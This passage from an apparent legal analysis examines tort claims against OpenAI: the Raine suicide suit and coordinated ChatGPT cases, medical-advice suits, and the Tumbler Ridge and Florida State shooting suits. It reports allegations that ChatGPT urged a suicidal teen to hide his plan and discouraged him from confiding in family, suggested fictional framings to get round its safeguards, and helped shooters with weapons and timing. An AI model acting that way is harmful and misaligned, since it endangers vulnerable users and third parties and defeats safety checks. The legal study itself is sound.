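A defamation claim cannot avoid content in this way, because the false statement is the injury. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck seeks to hold Google liable for false statements that its AI made. Even if AI output is speech, the First Amendment does not fully protect defamation, and Section 230 would protect Google only if the statements had come from someone else.

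## Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT suits: harm to the user

*Garcia* settled, so the plaintiff never had to prove that a chatbot caused a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, will have to prove that ChatGPT caused his death if their suit against OpenAI reaches trial. OpenAI deployed ChatGPT itself and cannot blame a separate deployer, so the dispute is mostly about what Adam would have done without ChatGPT and how far he counts as responsible for his own death.

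### What the parents allege

Adam's parents sued in August 2025 and revised their claims that autumn in a *First Amended Complaint* filed by their law firm, Edelson PC. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his anxiety. By January 2025 the conversations had turned to methods of suicide. He survived several attempts in March and early April and described them to ChatGPT. His parents allege that it sometimes suggested he get help, but also gave him practical information and offered to help with a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, they allege, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out.

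Much of the complaint concerns safeguards that OpenAI removed. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines told the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead, while ChatGPT still refused outright to reproduce copyrighted books.

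The copyright comparison is good evidence of breach because it suggests that OpenAI already had a fix that imposed little burden (B in the Hand formula). OpenAI can answer that a flat refusal does little harm to someone who wants a free book but may do a lot to someone in distress who has nobody else to talk to. The parents are also not entirely consistent, because they allege elsewhere that the model's specification still required it to refuse self-harm requests but undermined this by requiring it to assume good intentions.

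The parents also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week to launch GPT-4o one day before a Google event. The model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns. On the day the parents sued, the company acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. By March 2025, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

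Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but no safeguard ended a conversation or notified his family. The same software gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of zero. That score supports the claim that the safeguards were badly designed, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's systems detected the final emergency and failed to respond.

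### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer, the document in which a defendant denies allegations and lists defences, in November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Adam had told the chatbot that for several years before using it he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's lawyers counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted. They added that, by his own account, he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored.

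OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in a passage that Radio Royal quotes. It relied partly on its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking the rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists comparative fault and Section 230 among the other defences.

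Most of these defences depend on evidence about one teenager's life, so a judge is unlikely to resolve them at the outset. This makes them less useful to OpenAI than a ruling that it owed no duty.

### The coordinated cases

California can bring similar cases from different counties before one judge. As California Courts' *Civil Case Coordination* explains, a motion judge decides whether to combine them, and the state's chief justice then assigns a trial judge. In November 2025 seven sets of claimants asked to combine eight suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) and added four newer suits. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431.

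The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* summarises the original eight cases. Five concern the deaths of Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). In the other three, users Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin are suing over their own psychological injuries. One of the four added cases, *First County Bank*, concerns a user who killed his mother, so it belongs with the crimes in the next section.

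OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The Raines probably had the most to lose from delay, since OpenAI had already answered their complaint. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until the trial judge was appointed and barred further challenges to the pleadings until then. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a related suit over the suicide of the user in the First County Bank case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would fully resolve it, according to Daily Journal (2026). That ruling was about which court should go first and did not address causation.

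The coordinated group had 19 suits when the court appointed one of the claimants' lead lawyers, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. It had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

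Coordination makes the shared questions more important, because a single ruling on whether OpenAI owes users a duty, or whether ChatGPT is a product, could decide the direction of dozens of suits. Causation will still differ from one user to the next. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026. Their claims avoid some of this difficulty, because a state enforcing its consumer protection law generally need not prove why a particular person died.

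### Factual cause and the chat logs

California juries ask whether the defendant's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Carelessness normally doesn't count as one if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is therefore relevant, and his parents can hardly dispute it because their own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

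A prior illness does not by itself defeat the claim. Under a long-standing rule, defendants are liable for the full injury they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for the fractures even if a healthier person would only have been bruised. The Raines can likewise argue that ChatGPT caused Adam's death even though he had already been in danger for years. But they still have to show that he would probably have survived if OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

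Causation depends on what OpenAI should have done differently. If its failure was to supply information about methods, it can argue that Adam would have found the same information elsewhere. That argument is much harder to make about ChatGPT's message urging him to hide the evidence of his plan, because he had said what he wanted to do and why, and his family might well have found the evidence. The failure-to-warn claim depends on what his parents would have done. They allege that a proper warning would have led them to restrict or monitor his use, and they can testify about that.

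Chat logs are unusually good evidence for this inquiry. In most suicide cases, the family must reconstruct the person's last months from memories and perhaps a note. Here the parties have dated messages, including the referrals to crisis lines and any responses from Adam. The parents count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Those figures are compatible with OpenAI's 100 referrals. A jury would need to determine whether Adam acted on any of the referrals and whether the next few messages counteracted them.

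OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint in *Raine* quoted selectively from chats that need more context. In one well-known reply, ChatGPT suggested that it knew Adam better than his brother did. PolitiFact found that the reply was 384 words long and that the complaint's opening summary quoted about 40 of them. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them confidential.

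Even complete logs don't show what else happened in a user's life, such as what a friend said or what the user read on other websites. A conversation about suicide shortly before a death may also be a symptom of the crisis rather than a cause of it. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as estimating that about 1,500 people a week who had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT still died by suicide. The estimate is strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee the danger, but weak evidence that ChatGPT caused any one of those deaths, since many of these people would have been suicidal without it.

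The standard of proof makes this worse for claimants. Suppose a safeguard would have saved 100 of 300 users who died. Each family, knowing only that figure, could show a one-in-three chance that the safeguard would have saved their relative, and would lose because the law requires a chance above 50 percent. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeals court refused to compensate patients for a lost chance of survival unless they would probably have survived with timely treatment. The developer could therefore escape liability for all 300 deaths even though its carelessness caused 100 of them. Logs help because they can show which users the safeguard would probably have saved.

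Some newer claimants have better facts. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who allegedly had no history of mental illness. The group says that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will have no obvious alternative explanation. Claimants who survived can testify about how the conversations affected them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one such claimant, a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt.

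### Suicide as a superseding cause

Even if ChatGPT contributed to a suicide, OpenAI can deny proximate cause. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal link between earlier negligence and the death. California's leading statement of the rule comes from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself.

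The Court of Appeal reasoned that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it, but may be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. Someone who intends to cause serious distress is liable even for a suicide that the victim chose freely, provided the distress was a substantial factor in it, so the widow could sue.

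The exception for uncontrollable impulses is narrow. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), the Ninth Circuit considered it in the case of a 14-year-old who killed himself after a vice-principal threatened to punish him for joining a student walkout. The court found no evidence of such an impulse and ruled against his parents.

This rule could hurt the Raines badly, because the logs that help them prove factual cause also record months of planning. A jury might conclude that Adam was too ill to control himself, particularly given his age and repeated attempts, but OpenAI will point to the conversations in which he weighed dates and reasons. The Habib family could have even more trouble. A healthy boy whom a chatbot persuaded that death was freedom sounds like someone acting on a conviction. The absence of earlier illness helps the family prove factual cause but makes an uncontrollable impulse harder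 to prove.

Claimants can try to use the stricter rule for intentional harm. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and four of the original eight suits base negligence claims on that statute. Breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of carelessness, which would help claimants prove breach. McGuireWoods (2025) reports that Shamblin's parents try to meet the statute's requirement of a deliberate act by alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage suicide. They would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI intended the encouragement, or perhaps knew that it was almost certain to occur. Evidence that the company wanted longer conversations would not be enough.

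A better argument is that a user's suicide should not automatically excuse a developer for leaving out crisis safeguards, because a reasonable developer builds them knowing that some users may kill themselves. Courts reject the same excuse from a psychiatric hospital whose duty was to prevent a patient's suicide. The Third Restatement applies a similar idea to negligence generally, limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. This argument seems right, but *Tate* binds California trial judges until a higher court changes the rule or an appeals court issues a conflicting decision they can follow.

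### Nally and the duty of a counsellor

OpenAI's best precedent on duty is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a Los Angeles church, received counselling from its pastors, who were not licensed therapists. He survived an overdose in March 1979 and told a pastor that he would try again. He killed himself a few weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to professionals who could prevent his suicide.

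The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to prevent suicide. Earlier cases had imposed that duty on hospitals, which had patients in their care and control. The court refused to extend it to the pastors, who had no comparable control over Nally, and said that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. It also worried that liability would deter people from offering help. The connection between the pastors' conduct and the death was also weak, since Nally had seen several doctors and a pastor had encouraged him to keep seeing a psychiatrist.

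ChatGPT resembles the counsellors in *Nally* in some ways, since people bring it their troubles and it has no licence and no physical control over them. *Nally* could therefore defeat the failure-to-rescue parts of the Raine claim, such as the allegation that OpenAI should have notified Adam's parents after its software flagged his messages. The 377 flags help to prove that OpenAI knew he was at risk, but in *Nally* such knowledge was not enough to create a duty.

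But the pastors in *Nally* had not made the danger worse. Under *Brown*, the taekwondo case, a defendant that makes a danger worse owes a duty even without a special relationship. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him hide his injuries. *Nally* does not protect a counsellor who does those things. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, *Nally* matters even less, because a manufacturer has a duty to design a safe product whether or not it counsels anyone.

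The concern about deterring help is partly valid for chatbots. A developer that faces liability whenever a suicidal person uses its model might make the model refuse every conversation about despair, including those that would have helped. Losing those helpful conversations counts towards B, the burden of precautions in the Hand formula, so the concern is a better argument against finding breach than against finding a duty, especially for a company that sells a service to millions of people.

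### Misuse and comparative fault

In a California product case, OpenAI's misuse defence defeats the claim completely only if the misuse was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers asking a chatbot about suicide will not meet that test, because OpenAI had written rules for those conversations. The defence is somewhat stronger when a user repeatedly gets around the safeguards by claiming to write fiction. The Raines allege that Adam did this at one point, but also that ChatGPT had suggested the fictional explanation to him.

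Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages through comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the claimant's damages fall by the victim's percentage. California adopted this system for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict products liability three years later. The victim's fault also reduces what a family can recover for a death.

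Suppose an adult user dies after a long series of conversations with a chatbot, and the jury values the family's loss at $5 million. It finds the developer 49% responsible for removing a safeguard and the user 51% responsible for bypassing those that remained. In California the family receives $2.45 million. In Florida it receives nothing, because since 2023 the state has generally barred negligence claims when the claimant's side bears more than half the fault. If the jury had divided the blame equally, the family would have received $2.5 million in both states. North Carolina is one of the few states with the older rule that any fault by the victim usually bars the claim.

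A California jury would compare Adam with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience, which should reduce his share of the fault. Some courts don't count the plaintiff's fault at all when the defendant had a duty to protect people from themselves. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient who had taken an overdose jumped from a hospital window, and New Jersey's supreme court did not let the staff blame her for the kind of act they were supposed to prevent. If California judges applied that reasoning to chatbots, developers could not use comparative fault as a defense in many of the suicide cases. But *Cowan* involved professionals who had a patient in their care, a relationship that was missing in *Nally*.

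OpenAI may also try to assign fault to other people, such as relatives who missed warning signs. In California, each defendant pays damages for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a child's companionship, only in proportion to its own fault. These damages are usually a large part of the claim when a teenager dies, so any fault the jury assigns to others could save OpenAI a lot of money.

### Medical advice that users followed

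The suits over medical advice avoid the hardest of these problems because the users wanted to stay well. The Florida pastor who delayed seeking care did not choose to have an embolism, and the young woman who tapered off her epilepsy medication was following ChatGPT's schedule, according to her parents. A court can hardly treat following the advice as an independent act that breaks the causal link to the injury. The main dispute will instead be whether the users reasonably relied on the answer.

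Under the Second Restatement, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to someone who acts in reasonable reliance on it. California's supreme court accepted this principle in a 1990 case. A parole officer had allegedly assured a woman that a parolee would not come looking for her, and the parolee killed her. The officer may have had no duty to say anything, but once he spoke he had to take reasonable care. Her children still had to allege that she had relied on his assurance.

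That case is a better comparison for a chatbot than the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*, because the officer was answering one person about her own situation. Whether a user relied reasonably on a chatbot's answer would depend on details that the chat log usually preserves. A user who describes a sore calf and gets a confident reply that it can wait until Monday has a fairly good case. Someone who stops an anti-seizure drug against a neurologist's instructions, after the chatbot has warned them several times to ask a doctor first, has a much weaker one. A developer that advertises its model as a source of health information will also find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed the answer.

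How much a user's poor judgment matters depends on how the claimant frames the suit. In a claim based on false information, unreasonable reliance defeats the case, because the claimant must prove reasonable reliance. In an ordinary negligence or product claim, the user's poor judgment may only reduce the damages. Claimants therefore have a reason to challenge the model's design as well as its answer. For example, they might complain that the model discussed changes in medication without checking whether a doctor was involved.

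The parents in the epilepsy case also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360. Unlicensed practice does not prove negligence on its own. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient injured by an unlicensed chiropractor still had to show that he lacked the skill or care of a qualified practitioner, although the state's legislature later made unlicensed practice evidence of negligence. The allegation may be more useful for setting the standard of care. If a court compares the tapering schedule with what a competent doctor would have prescribed, the parents can prove breach with medical experts and may not need to show how a reasonable developer trains a model.

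## The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings: crimes committed by users

When a ChatGPT user attacks someone, the victim has usually not relied on anything the chatbot wrote. OpenAI can hardly blame such a victim the way it blames Adam Raine, but it can blame the attacker and argue that it had no duty to stop the attack. Two groups of suits test those arguments, one over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the other over the shooting at Florida State University.

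### What OpenAI knew in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) sets out the plaintiffs' account. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The company's investigations team read the conversations, decided they posed a credible threat to real people, and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

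The newer complaints allege that the company's public relations staff, under global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. The dispute could affect a jury's opinion of OpenAI, but the investigators' conclusion matters more to the negligence claim because it is evidence that the company could foresee an attack. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for the decision, but his apology does not settle whether the company had a legal duty, since people often regret omissions that the law permits.

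Less is public about what ChatGPT told her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in the magazine *Mother Jones*. They reported that the chatbot called her 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

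Seven sets of victims and relatives sued OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province sued later that month. Including the school district's claim, the total had reached 41 by November. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

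### What ChatGPT allegedly told the Florida gunman

Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, is accused of killing two men and wounding six other people at Florida State in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026.

Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified firearms from photographs Ikner uploaded and told him how to load and operate them, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). It also allegedly told him that the student union was busiest between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. IBTimes UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'* reports that the attack began at about 11:57. State authorities say the chatbot also told him that an attack gets more media attention if children are involved. According to a Florida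 Phoenix review described by Orlando Weekly, Ikner and ChatGPT exchanged 13,000 messages over about 13 months, ending minutes before the shooting.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Several survivors have also sued, including Reese Gourley, who filed in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI's argument for dismissal is that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is stronger here than in Tumbler Ridge, because the published accounts of Joshi's suit don't mention any employee who read the conversations and raised an alarm.

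### The request to move the cases to Canada

OpenAI first responded to the Tumbler Ridge suits by arguing that they belong in Canada. It relied on forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a US court dismiss a case it has the power to hear if a foreign court is adequate and clearly more suitable. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the police, the mental-health providers, the school officials and much of the evidence about causation are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel witnesses to testify. The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California.

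They also told the court that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs. That argument may not help them much. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court approved sending suits over a Scottish plane crash to Scotland, although the defendants had made the plane and its propeller in the United States. It held that less favourable law abroad should not ordinarily carry much weight.

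*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that British Columbia's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's. The plaintiffs have a better answer to this claim, because the province itself sued in California three days after that report. It also opposed OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs secret. A dismissal on this ground would not decide whether OpenAI was negligent, and the families could sue again in Canada, but the lower damages there might make many of the cases too expensive to pursue.

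On 18 November OpenAI also asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits on their merits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (see the *Garcia* section). Corley ordered most of the chat logs released on 3 December, except advice about weapons and explosives. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to "an individual who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The order concerned only whether the logs should stay secret, and by early December she had apparently not ruled on either request to dismiss.

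### Helping an attacker and failing to report one

The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's answers helped or encouraged the attacker, and that OpenAI should have told the police. News reports tend to treat these as one claim, but a developer can face either without the other. If a model refused every question about guns, but employees read the requests and realised that the user was planning a massacre, the victims could complain only about the failure to tell the police. They could complain only about the model's help if it coached the killer through every step and no human saw the conversation.

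Under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, only the claim that OpenAI failed to call the police requires a special relationship, because closing an account without calling them leaves the public no worse off than if OpenAI had never looked at it. Improving an ammunition device would make a danger worse, so the ordinary duty of care would apply to that claim.

Some allegations are hard to classify as acts or omissions. Joshi says that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT with guardrails that would alert someone when the police might need to investigate. She presents this as a design defect, but she describes a failure to report. OpenAI's failure to notice the second account in Tumbler Ridge looks like an omission, but the company was actively supplying answers to a person it had decided to ban. A plaintiff would benefit from stressing the answers, since a claim based on them would not require a special relationship.

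### The duty to warn

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the leading case on warning potential victims. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

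California's supreme court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, even though the victim was a stranger to the therapist. But the court also held that the campus police had no duty to warn the victim, because knowing about the threat and having detained the patient, Poddar, did not create a sufficient relationship.

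Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the Tumbler Ridge school, relies on *Tarasoff*. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers, McIntyre reports, that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That answer is not decisive, because the court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on a relationship, and California's 1985 statute on the subject mainly protects therapists, by limiting their liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI cannot claim that protection if it is not a therapist.

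The lack of a licence still reflects a real difference in the work. A therapist examines a patient, forms a professional judgment and can sometimes begin the process of having the patient confined, whereas OpenAI's investigators read text from an account. They resemble the campus police in *Tarasoff* more than the psychologist. Under *Nally*, the case about the pastors, counselling a troubled person does not by itself create a therapist's duties in California.

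The plaintiffs could instead rely on OpenAI's control over the user. In *Brown*, the Court of Appeal held that USA Taekwondo had a special relationship with the abusive coach because it could bar him from coaching at its events. The US Olympic Committee, which controlled the federation but not the coach, was not held liable. OpenAI can similarly suspend a user. However, the coach needed the federation's approval to reach many of his victims, while Van Rootselaar did not need a ChatGPT account to enter a school. OpenAI's control over accounts seems a good reason to require care about what ChatGPT provides to users, but a weaker reason to require OpenAI to protect others from everything those users might do.

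A court might also ask whom OpenAI had a duty to warn. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. California's supreme court found no duty to warn, partly because he had threatened no identifiable person and a general warning would have done little good. If Van Rootselaar never specified a school or a victim, OpenAI can cite *Thompson*. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI should have called the police, which requires only that someone be able to identify the user.

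A duty can also arise from a voluntary undertaking. Someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, but generally only if the carelessness increased the danger or people relied on the protection. OpenAI had a team to investigate threats and a standard for reporting them, but it is hard to see how anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on either. Bond quotes the company's public statement that it notifies police of imminent and credible risks, but the company made that statement after the shooting.

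If the plaintiffs do establish a special relationship, the judge must then decide whether policy justifies an exemption. The considerations come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a case about a guest who injured his hand on a cracked bathroom tap. They are:

- how foreseeable the harm was and how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it
- how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the harm
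- how morally blameworthy the conduct was
- how far liability would prevent future harm
- what burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community
- whether insurance is available at a reasonable cost

Under *Brown*, these factors can limit a duty but cannot create one. Foreseeability and blame favour the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, at least on their account of the investigators' advice. OpenAI will stress the burden, especially the loss of privacy and the number of false alarms. Suppose a developer's investigators judge 1,000 users a year to be credible threats, and ten of them would attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 would send the police to 990 people who would not have attacked anyone, and some of those visits could end badly for a person in a mental-health crisis. But preventing ten attacks might save dozens of lives, and a duty of reasonable care would require a sensible threshold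 for reporting and a competent decision about whether a user had crossed it, not a report in every case.

The burden is therefore a weak reason to exempt developers even when trained staff have already identified a credible threat, but a much better reason not to require developers to search every conversation for signs of danger. But if the duty depends on actual knowledge, a company could avoid it by reviewing fewer conversations.

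*Jane Doe*, a stalking case in San Francisco, raises the duty to warn on narrower facts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that OpenAI had once deactivated the man's account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", yet warned none of the people named in his chats. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers asked for an order keeping him off ChatGPT and requiring notice to other potential victims and the police. Because Doe was identifiable and still alive, a warning could have been specific and useful. She still has to show a special relationship if her claim rests only on OpenAI's failure to warn.

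Florida's courts have been less willing to impose a duty to warn. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* even for a psychiatrist, reasoning that violence is too hard to predict. Joshi would therefore struggle to win on a failure to warn, and her stronger claim is probably that ChatGPT helped Ikner.

Factual cause is another obstacle to the reporting claim. The plaintiffs must show that the Canadian police would probably have acted on a report in June 2025, and that their action would have prevented the attack the following February. Seizing guns might have prevented it, but the police might only have had a short conversation at the door, which might not have been enough. The evidence about what the police would have done is mostly in British Columbia, which is one reason OpenAI's request to move the cases has some merit.

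### When a crime cuts the causal link

The claim that ChatGPT helped an attacker does not require a special relationship, but OpenAI can argue that the crime was a superseding cause. *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910) illustrates the traditional rule. A railway carelessly derailed a tank car, petrol ran into the street, and a man's match set off an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway was liable if he had dropped the match by accident, because careless sparks were to be expected, but not if he had set the fire maliciously.

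Courts make an exception when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried an 18-year-old woman past her stop, and the conductor told her to walk back through a hollow known for the vagrants who camped there. Two men raped her. Virginia's supreme court held that the railway could be liable because the risk of an attack made the conductor's instruction careless. Under the Second Restatement, a third person's act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent.

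The rule makes the outcome depend on how the developer was careless. Suppose a model gives wrong doses for a common painkiller because the developer did not check its medical answers. A patient who accidentally takes too much can sue, but a man whose wife deliberately poisons him with one of those doses probably cannot, because the reason to check the answers was to prevent accidental overdoses. If the developer instead carelessly failed to stop the model from helping people who say they want to kill, the poisoning is the kind of harm the missing safeguard was meant to prevent. It would make little sense to excuse the developer because the predicted crime occurred.

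Joshi and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs describe the second kind of carelessness. OpenAI's rules and monitoring were aimed partly at violence, so it is difficult to argue that shootings in general were unforeseeable. OpenAI can more plausibly argue that Ikner's questions about loading a gun and busy lunch hours looked innocent when he asked them, so no reasonable system would have identified an attack. That argument is mainly about breach, which a jury would normally decide.

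*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) helps claimants in California. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because the broadcast itself had created the risk, so the victim's family did not need to show a special relationship. *Weirum* is a good precedent for a suit over a chatbot that urges a user towards violence, but a weaker one if the chatbot only answers a neutral question, because the station had actively given its listeners a reason to speed.

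In *Vining v. Avis* (1977), Florida's supreme court let a jury decide whether Avis, the car-rental company, was responsible for an accident caused by a thief in one of its cars. The car was left unattended at Miami's airport with the keys in the ignition, in an area where thefts were common. The thief's crime did not end the claim because it was arguably foreseeable that someone would steal the car and drive it recklessly.

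Even when the crime does not defeat the claim, it can reduce what a developer pays. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a Californian jury assigned 75% of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim, so the bar owed only 20% of the damages for non-financial losses. Under that rule, a developer found 10% at fault for a family's loss of companionship, valued at $10 million, would owe $1 million for that loss. In a 1997 case about a shooting in a Wal-Mart car park, however, Florida's supreme court refused to let a negligent defendant shift part of the blame to the criminal whose attack it should have prevented. A 2023 statute changed this for property owners, but a chatbot developer is not being sued as a property owner. Joshi could therefore recover far more from OpenAI than a Californian plaintiff with the same losses and the same verdict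 on fault.

### Gun makers and negligent entrustment

Developers can point out that courts have usually protected companies much more directly connected to shootings than AI developers are. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that manufacturers had carelessly let their guns reach the criminal market. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed them no duty. The number of potential claimants was enormous, and the manufacturers' connection to the killings was remote because a gun typically passed through a distributor, a dealer and at least one legal buyer before a criminal got it.

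The reasoning in *Hamilton* does not easily apply to ChatGPT. The court explained that a duty is more likely when the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. Beretta had never dealt with the gunmen, whereas Ikner had exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, a service OpenAI could change or withdraw at any time. *Hamilton* is a stronger precedent for a developer whose model reaches the criminal through several other businesses.

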